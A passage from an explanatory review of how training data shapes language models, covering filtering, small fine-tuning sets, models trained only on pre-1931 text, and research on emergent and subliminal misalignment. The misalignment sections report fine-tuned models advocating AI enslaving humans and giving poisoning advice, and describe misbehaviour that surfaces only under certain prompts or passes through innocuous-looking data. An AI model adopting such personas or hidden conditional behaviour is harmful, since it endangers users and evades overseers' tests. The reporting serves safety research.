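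Chai and Xiong also estimated that a model can make about $2.7(D/N)^{0.24}$ passes over its data before repeated tokens are worth, on average, half as much as fresh ones. Here $D$ is the total number of training tokens and $N$ is the number of parameters. The formula gives roughly 5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and 10 at 300. Extending it to phi-4's 700 tokens per parameter gives 13, close to the 13.8 passes that phi-4 made over most of its synthetic text.

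Larger models should be trained for fewer passes over a filtered corpus of a fixed size. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model. A filter tuned on small models could therefore be too strict for a large one.

The order of the repetitions also matters. Training on one part of the corpus several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, far more than the 0.03 in the example, even though the model saw every token equally often. More predictable text also lost value faster with repetition. This could be a problem for educational filters if they keep text that is more uniform than the rest of the web, though Chai and Xiong didn't test filtered text.

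How much a model gains from repeated text may also depend on the type of model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies Muennighoff and colleagues' framework to diffusion models and reports that they make better use of repeated text than models that predict one token at a time.

### Looser filters for longer runs

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, tested whether the best filter changes with compute. They used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. When a model trained on 128 million examples, counting repeats, a popular filter that keeps about 10% of the pairs beat using the whole pool by 7.5 percentage points, averaged over 18 tests. Beyond 450 million examples, when the model had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times, using the whole pool was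 better.

They also ranked the pairs with a stronger filter and estimated how quickly each tenth of the data became less useful when repeated. The best tenth was the most useful at first, but after four passes it improved the model less than the fourth-best tenth did on its first pass. Keeping the top 10% was therefore best for runs of up to about 100 million examples, the top 20% for up to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that.

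The exact crossover points won't carry over to language models, because CLIP learns by comparing each image-text pair with many others and its developers often make 30 or 40 passes over the data. But the best share of data to keep probably rises with compute for language models too, as it did in language-model experiments where researchers selected web pages to match benchmarks.

DCLM's results seem to conflict with this, since Li and colleagues found that filters ranked in much the same order at every scale. The correlation between scores on small models and on 6.9-billion-parameter models ranged from 0.84 to 0.98. But the contest provides a larger pool for longer training runs. A filter that keeps 1.6% of the pool leaves 7.4 billion tokens for the smallest run, which trains on 8.2 billion, and about 250 billion for the largest, which trains on 276 billion. Every model makes roughly one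 pass over its data, so the contest hardly tests the harm from repetition. The results are good evidence that small models can identify good text, but weak evidence about how much of it a long run should keep.

The starting text also affects how much a filter helps. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 4.2-billion-parameter models on 84 billion tokens. Keeping only the quarter of the text that was most predictable to a model trained on Wikipedia improved the results, even though the model saw that text almost twice. Removing duplicates, which meant four passes over the remaining text, didn't help. Filtering worked better on a noisier corpus, so they recommend filtering only noisy text and otherwise repeating the data or adding code.

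There is less evidence from very long runs. Su and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on as many tokens. Their model scored 70.3 on MMLU, against 65.3 for Llama, but it was behind on six of the ten tests and only half a point ahead on average. This shows that the corpus is good enough for a long run, but not that a looser filter beats a stricter one, because the two models differ in much more than their filters. A better test would be to train the same model on DCLM-Baseline for 15 trillion tokens, long enough that repeating the data should start to hurt performance.

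Rewriting may avoid some of the trade-off. In Su and colleagues' experiment, replacing four of the eight passes over the best documents with rewritten versions raised the average score from 55.8 to 56.7. The gain is small and may come partly from the question-and-answer format, but rewriting costs much less than finding new text of the same quality, if such text exists.

### What educational filters leave out

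To see which subjects FineWeb-Edu loses, Penedo and colleagues took 50,000 pages from before and after filtering and grouped them by topic. The filter strongly favoured education, history, culture and politics. Pages about business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and property became less common. Penedo and colleagues had written the rating prompt around school-level knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

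The filter also affects which dialects the model learns. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse than the FineWeb model at predicting tweets in African American English, but better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code. A dialect used mostly in conversation rarely looks like a school lesson, so a filter can remove it without anyone intending to. MMLU and ARC wouldn't reveal the loss because they are written in standard English.

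Filtering probably also causes models to learn fewer obscure facts. Details about a minor film or a small company mostly appear on the kinds of pages the filter removes, and a model generally needs to see a fact many times to learn it. But neither Penedo and colleagues nor Su and colleagues tested obscure facts in their main comparisons, so the size of the loss is unknown. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that the loss may even be acceptable, since including facts too rare to learn can interfere with learning more common ones.

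The FineWeb-Edu model was also worse at predicting 4chan text. The educational filter therefore seems to remove some abusive text, although its makers designed it only to find instructive pages. They didn't test whether removing this text made the model easier to align, and they evaluated the model without instruction tuning.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their largest DCLM model as an assistant. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, it won 16.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% for Google's Gemma and 22.9% for Llama 3 8B. They had worried that instruction tuning might add less if the web pages were selected for resembling an assistant's answers, but found that it still helped. This is modest evidence that the filter doesn't make a model harder to turn into a helpful assistant, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse harmful requests.

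## LIMA, s1 and emergent misalignment: a few thousand fine-tuning examples

Fine-tuning sets can be small enough for one person to read, and a few thousand examples can change how a model answers almost any question, whereas a single page of a huge pretraining corpus has little effect. Researchers have used fine-tuning sets of this size to turn a base model into an assistant and to bring out mathematical skill, and one group accidentally made a model hostile.

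### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

In early 2023, developers trained assistants on instruction datasets, some with millions of examples. Many then added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa base model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

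LIMA tested the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Under this hypothesis, alignment then teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the ways of writing it has already learned. If that is true, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

In LIMA, a high-quality example is one that resembles what a helpful assistant would write. Zhou and colleagues wanted the questions to be as varied as possible and the replies to share one style. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing set of language tasks. On Stack Exchange, they picked highly rated questions from many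 different communities and kept the top answer only if its score from readers was at least 10. They dropped answers that were very short or very long, were written in the first person or referred to other answers.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's reply equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's reply in the other 57% of cases. LIMA beat a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. The test may favour LIMA a little, because its makers wrote 230 of the 300 prompts and acknowledge contact between the people who wrote the training prompts and those who wrote the test prompts.

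To find out why so few examples were enough, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade its helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Filtered Stack Exchange data also did better than wikiHow, where the articles are good but every prompt is a how-to question. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made almost no difference.

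LIMA was less reliable on safety. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a sedating drug and explained how to give it. Although a thousand examples were enough to teach LIMA the manner of an assistant, the 13 on harmful requests were too few to teach it to recognise one that wasn't stated openly. The experiment doesn't show how many examples that would have taken.

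### A thousand worked solutions

Two projects in early 2025 applied the same idea to mathematics. Both started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on long solutions that show the full reasoning. Their main test was AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a competition for strong American high-school students.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model write out a solution to each. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, then every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. To choose the final 1,000, they repeatedly picked a subject area at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with longer solutions. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

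They compared this selection with several alternatives:

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected questions | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 random questions | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,029 questions | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The selected questions did about as well as the full set with under 2% of the computing time. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between the selected and random sets is four problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, random selection came within 2.4 points of careful selection. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come simply from training on long worked solutions, with careful selection adding something on the hardest problems.

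A grader found that only 53.6% of the selected solutions reached the right answer. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones on purpose, because they wanted examples of how to work through a problem.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, used a stricter selection, starting with tens of millions of problems and keeping 817 that even strong reasoning models often failed. They gathered solutions from people and models, discarded those with wrong answers, and chose the ones that explained the difficult steps at length and included checks of the work. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME, up from 16.5% before fine-tuning. The same starting model scored 50.2% when trained on 114,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and only 6.5% when trained on 100,000 solutions from NuminaMath, an older collection.

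The NuminaMath result is weak evidence about the effect of the number of examples, because the model got worse than it had been before training, and Ye and colleagues blame the dataset's uncurated reasoning. The comparison with the 114,000 solutions is fairer, though that set also covers science, code and puzzles. A separate test used the same problems and varied only the solutions. Training on the best-explained solutions gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst, which is good evidence that the way a solution is written matters.

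### What the starting model already knew

Both teams accept the objection that their models had learned the mathematics before either project began. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already exposed their model to a great deal of reasoning and that the 1,000 examples merely activated it.

Ye and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and size as the newer model, but its pretraining data was poorer, particularly in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning, it scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. The 817 examples couldn't make up for the difference between the two starting models.

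However, both starting models had already been post-trained as assistants, so some of the advantage may come from that earlier fine-tuning and not from pretraining. The 817 examples were enough to finish training that earlier stages had begun. The same reasoning suggests that a small fine-tuning set would help an attacker much less if the model had never learned the relevant knowledge.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, started from true base models and measured what happens as the fine-tuning set grows. They trained models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that need several steps. Performance $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

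$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted for each model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$, at least over the range they tested.

They also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. phi-1's jump in performance after training on coding exercises could likewise reflect both a better grasp of the format and some new skill.

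Another of their experiments casts doubt on LIMA's measure of success. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems, compared with 46.5% for the maths version. Yet GPT-4o, asked which reply was better, chose the LIMA version's 84% of the time and the maths version's less than 1%. A judge can evidently prefer a well-presented wrong answer. LIMA's preference results are therefore good evidence about style, but weak evidence that 1,000 examples had brought out everything the base model could do.

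The hypothesis seems about right for the style of a reply but too strong for skill. Although 59 times more data barely helped in s1, more data was still useful, at least when a stronger teacher model wrote it. A version of the same Qwen model trained on 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 examples scored 72.6% on AIME.

### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

If a small dataset can bring out abilities from pretraining, it might also bring out bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, discovered this in early 2025 while studying whether models can describe their own habits (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each followed by a reply with a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. A user might ask for a function that copies a file and get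 one that a hacker could exploit.

The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also praised Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans, and suggested that a woman tired of her husband bake him muffins with antifreeze. None of this was in the training data. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. It appeared in 20% of answers to a small group of questions and 5.9% of answers to a larger group. The lower figure is the better estimate, because the researchers picked the small group after seeing which questions gave interesting results.

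Several controls help narrow down the cause. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers, and neither did models fine-tuned on secure code. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model did, yet the insecure-code model refused to provide a recipe for napalm. So fine-tuning on insecure code hadn't just removed the model's refusals.

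The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the request, so that the user asked for flawed code for teaching. Models trained on this version appeared aligned on ordinary questions, though *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that they still wrote insecure code about as often. The models seem to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it. Giving a teacher the flawed code they asked for is good behavior, unlike slipping a flaw into someone's program.

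### A villain from the pretraining data

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and looked for its cause inside the model. They first showed that data other than code can also cause it. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and maths, with both correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on the incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every subject, while fine-tuning on the correct ones didn't. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtle errors, which are harder to spot by eye, did slightly more harm than obvious ones.

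They compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They looked for features that had become more active and tested the leading candidates by steering. Pushing the original GPT-4o towards the feature with the strongest effect produced misaligned answers, and pushing the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed them. In ordinary text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona. Several other influential features related to sarcasm.

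In their explanation, a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes a villain more active, because this raises the probability of that advice and so lowers the loss. The villain's other habits also show up on unrelated questions. On this account, fine-tuning selects from what the model learned in pretraining, much as in LIMA, but here it selects a harmful character.

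Wang and colleagues found further support using reinforcement learning. They trained the reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A reward is only a number and carries far less information than a written example, so the model had probably already learned the bad character. One such model described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning can predict how aligned its answers will be afterwards, which also suggests that much of the effect was already present in the model.

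The steering results are good evidence that the persona feature can cause misalignment, but they don't show that it is the whole mechanism. Different bad datasets produced different patterns of bad behaviour, and no single feature matched any of those patterns.

### How much good data it takes to repair the damage

Realigning a misaligned model seemed to take very little good data. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps on batches of four examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so good data from another subject mainly corrected the model's behaviour outside programming.

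They also mixed good and bad data from the start. Misalignment appeared when 75% of the code examples were insecure, and when 25% of the health advice examples were bad. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% bad data, when behavioural tests still detected no misalignment.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a piece of Python text, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned with 20% insecure code in the mixture.

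In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Similarly, a model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt looked like code. Even GPT-4.1 trained on the control data with teaching requests became misaligned when the prompt mentioned an educational purpose.

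Adding the good data was worthwhile because it made bad behaviour rarer. But the few hundred examples had partly taught the model to behave well only in some contexts, so a developer who tested only ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that the model was fixed.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted being misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They studied only one model, but the result suggests that some of the apparent realignment may depend on superficial features of the text, such as length.

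### How general is the effect?

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, ran the largest replication. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code. They compared each with a control copy trained on secure code, since almost any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little. Given the prompt "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 continued "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version wrote about confronting the person with a gun.

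Only two of the 12 models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the strength of the effect. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, so stopping early would have prevented most of the harm with little loss in coding performance.

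The type of data matters as well as the size of the model. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Imperial College London found that models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sporting advice gave malicious answers 40% of the time. But when *Activation Oracles* (2025) mixed similar datasets with an equal amount of ordinary conversation, only one of six small models became significantly misaligned, giving misaligned answers 18% of the time.

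Newer models may be somewhat more robust to emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) benchmarked eight open models after fine-tuning them on 13 narrow datasets. The two most recent, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least susceptible, but among the other six, newer models weren't consistently less susceptible than older ones. So emergent misalignment is real, but fine-tuning a small model on flawed data doesn't usually cause it.

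### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from training data that seems to contain no sign of it, whereas a careful reviewer could have found the flaws in the insecure code. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often when asked for its own. They called this subliminal learning and showed that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in a similar way.

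The effect was strong when the teacher and student started as the same model, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. A simplified calculation shows why a shared start would help. Suppose both models start with parameters $\theta$, and acquiring the trait moves the teacher to $\theta + v$, where $v$ is small. On any given input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes with each parameter. If the student takes a small training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

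$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert Jv \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step can't point away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting parameters has a different $J$, so this guarantee doesn't hold. Real training takes many steps on sampled text, so the calculation explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

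In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found that the shared start isn't strictly necessary. They trained many pairs of small Pythia models and compared each student with control students whose numbers came from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more than every control did, and the typical increase in preference in those cases, in percentage points.

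| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer occurred even between models with different architectures, but it was generally much weaker. These models have only 160 million parameters, so the figures may not apply to large assistants. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that in a Qwen model the effect weakened or vanished when the instructions placed before the conversation differed between training and testing.

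*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the signal to a few tokens at which teachers with different traits would have written different things. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in larger models from another family. Part of the signal can therefore be as simple as how often the teacher writes each number. A statistical comparison might detect that, but a person reading the sequences wouldn't.

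### Judging quality by reading

Most quality filters, including FineWeb-Edu's, rate a text by its content. Subliminal learning is a problem for these filters because a text can look harmless and still change a model trained on it. Tang and colleagues had the student model write the training text itself, while the teacher model supplied only its probabilities for each next token. The student still picked up the teacher's preference. Developers increasingly use this method in post-training, and inspecting the text would reveal almost nothing about what the teacher was passing on.

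The risk depends on which model generated the data. phi-1's exercises came from GPT-3.5, an unrelated model, so we expect little of this kind of transfer. A developer who trains a new assistant on text from an earlier version of the same model has more reason to worry. Testing the teacher isn't a complete safeguard. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the beginning, the teacher remained about as biased but passed on much less of the bias.

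Reading the training examples is still useful for catching insecure code or bad medical advice, but it doesn't show how widely training on them will harm the model's behavior. A better check is to fine-tune one copy of the model on the new data and another on a matched control set, then compare their answers to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that some of the questions should resemble the training data, because a model can misbehave on those and behave well on all the others.

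## Models trained only on old texts: cut-offs of 1913 and 1930

Fine-tuning on a small dataset mostly draws on what a model has already learned in pretraining. Models trained only on old text show what happens when pretraining leaves something out. Their training data is limited by date, rather than by vocabulary as in TinyStories, so it is usually clear which facts and inventions the data should not contain.

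*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1913 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is related to the question only by cause and effect. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that showing a modern model examples of period prose didn't make it write in a period style. Fine-tuning on such prose fooled an automated judge but not human readers. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text.

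### Two historical corpora

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913, the last year before the First World War. Almost 98% of the corpus's 54 billion tokens come from books in Harvard Library's collections. The rest come from sources including parliamentary debates, scientific papers and records of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The model was trained on 140 billion tokens, or about 2.6 passes over the corpus.

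talkie, released in April 2026, has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report training it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cut-off because older works are out of copyright in the United States. By the approximation $6ND$, talkie took more than three times as much compute as TypewriterLM.

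All this text was originally on paper, and the software that turns scans into text (optical character recognition, or OCR) makes many mistakes. In a scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, for example, "Emerald City" became "Emerald Cit4". Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary OCR text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple rules for cleaning the text raised this to about 70%. Modern AI systems transcribe more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts, so Levine and colleagues avoided them and are building their own OCR system.

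Luo and colleagues dealt with the problem mainly by discarding text. They kept only the Harvard books with high OCR quality scores and dropped any remaining paragraph under 100 characters. They also rejoined words that the software had split.

Other models trained only on old texts include Ranke-4B, a family with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946 trained on 80 billion tokens, and TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model. ChronoGPT has much more recent cut-offs, with a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, so that researchers can test forecasts on a model that hasn't seen the outcome.

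### How later text gets in

Old books often carry modern additions, such as editors' footnotes and library stamps. Luo and colleagues removed the stamps, along with web addresses and publishers' details, and trained their own tokenizer so that its vocabulary would contain no modern words. Yet their model, TypewriterLM, could still give 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. The researchers traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. For serials, the catalogue date can be the year of the first volume, so volumes printed decades later passed the date filter. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the corpus included recent volumes of a congressional journal that started in 1789.

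Ranke-4B's developers use a more cautious rule. According to DGoettlich, the team drops documents with doubtful dates and uses the latest date when several are possible (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). This would catch many such serials if the catalogue lists the later dates.

For talkie, Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to spot anachronistic runs of words and filtered out the documents it flagged. A smaller, earlier version still produced information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model can produce some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The developers didn't release the training text with the model, as Willison (2026) noted, so outsiders couldn't trace this information to particular documents.

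To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked the models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. An answer counted only if it gave the right year and some correct detail that wasn't in the question. The best TypewriterLM version answered 6.2% of the questions about events before its cut-off and 0.1% of those about later events. For talkie's assistant version, the figures were 34.5% and 0.0%.

These leakage figures are probably too low. The model talkie scored zero on later events, although its developers had found that it contained information about some of them. A model that recalls only 6% of the events in its main corpus will also fail to recall most of what leaked in.

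Both teams also measured how well their models predict short descriptions of historical events, using

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total loss}}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

A higher value means the model gave the text a lower probability. On Luo and colleagues' events, the TypewriterLM base model's average rose from 1.24 before its cut-off to 1.60 after it, and the talkie base model's average rose from 1.14 to 1.61. A modern Llama model's average stayed about level across the same decades. This is good evidence that the filters removed most later text, but a few leaked documents would hardly affect an average.

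### What the cut-off costs

Luo and colleagues compared the historical models with GPT-2 XL (2019) and Qwen3-4B (2025) on the school science questions in ARC and the everyday scenes in HellaSwag. They also made two variants of HellaSwag. The first kept only questions on timeless topics, such as cooking and fishing. For the second, Claude rewrote some of those questions in the style and setting of an earlier century, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

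| Base model | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | Timeless topics | Old style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24B | 43.3% | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 13B | 55.8% | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55B | 50.8% | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 77.4% | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

On the original HellaSwag, talkie needed eight times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL to reach about the same score. Removing modern topics changed little, so missing facts explain little of the historical models' weakness on this test. Language style mattered far more. Rewriting the questions cut Qwen's lead over talkie from 16 points to less than 2, mostly because Qwen did worse. This suggests that each model does best on text that resembles its training data.

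Qwen and talkie also differ in much besides the age of their text. For a fairer comparison, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, the web corpus from which FineWeb-Edu was filtered, using talkie's architecture and the same amount of compute. talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap.

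About half of the gap therefore seems to come from the date itself. Levine and colleagues suspect that OCR errors and a different range of subjects explain the rest. They haven't separated these two effects, and in the notes to their code, published as talkie-lm, they warn that the two corpora differ significantly in subject matter. Training another twin on web text with artificial OCR errors would help show how much these errors matter.

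The twins had the same size and compute, so they trained on about the same number of tokens, and scarcity can't explain the gap between them. Repetition did little harm to TypewriterLM, whose 140 billion tokens were equivalent to about 136 billion unrepeated ones by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula. But scarcity limits how long such models can train. Both historical models got about 20 tokens per parameter, while phi-4 got about 700. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they expect to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

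### Can a model from 1930 learn to program?

No text from before 1931 contains a Python program, so talkie is an unusually clean test of whether a model can learn a new skill from its prompt. This also matters for models trained without hazardous knowledge, because a user could paste the missing text into the prompt.

Levine and colleagues tested historical models of several sizes, and their modern twins, on problems from HumanEval. Each prompt gave a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, followed by the problem, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. The historical models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, but improved slowly with scale. All their correct answers were either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to code in the prompt. In the best example, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter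 five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by copying the encoder and changing one plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows some understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model given 100 attempts could also find a one-character edit by luck. The result mostly shows that, for models of this size, a few examples weren't enough to replace the missing training data.

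Fine-tuning worked much better. In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer called ricdomolm reports training talkie on 100,000 examples of an AI agent working through software tasks. The model then solved an average of 20 out of 446 problems from SWE-bench Verified, or 4.5%. After the same training, the modern twin solved an average of about 26, or 5.8%, according to *talkie-web-coder*. Two of the twin's three test runs were no better than talkie's best, so the difference may be due to chance.

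Both scores are very low, and the twin learned from general web pages rather than a large collection of code. Still, a model whose pretraining data didn't mention computers nearly caught up with one that had read about them throughout pretraining. The 817 maths solutions in LIMO couldn't make up for weak pretraining, but 100,000 examples may make up for much of it. A developer who removes a subject from pretraining should expect that someone with enough data can teach the model some of it.

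### Teaching the models to follow instructions

A historical base model needs post-training before it can hold a conversation, but the usual example conversations are full of modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues first turned old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, into questions and answers. They then had talkie write replies to new prompts and trained it to write more like the ones Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged better. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they fine-tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

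This made talkie more helpful, at least as judged by Claude, but it also introduced modern habits. After this kind of training, the smaller version wrote in listicles. Levine and colleagues hope to use historical models as judges.

Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every answer in their training data to be built from a passage written before 1913, using only words from that passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Claude wrote questions to fit 1,000 of these answers, and people checked them for modern knowledge. The researchers fine-tuned one version of TypewriterLM on this set plus 30 longer dialogues. For another version, they trained the base model to write the questions, which gave about 288,000 question-answer pairs.

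The restrictions probably reduced performance somewhat. In a comparison judged by GPT-4o-mini, the version trained on the small set won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, a historical model less than half its size that was trained on answers written by modern models. The same version did significantly worse than talkie on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions. The version trained on the larger set performed about as well as talkie on three of the four measures. LIMA got better results from a thousand examples, but it started from a much stronger base model.

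Instruction tuning also made the models much better at answering questions about history. On Luo and colleagues' questions about events before the cut-off, talkie's score rose from 2.9% to 34.5% and TypewriterLM's from 0.9% to 6.2%. Much of this knowledge was presumably already in the base models, which hadn't learned to answer questions. For talkie, the encyclopedia entries and conversations with Claude may also have added facts.

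### Period values

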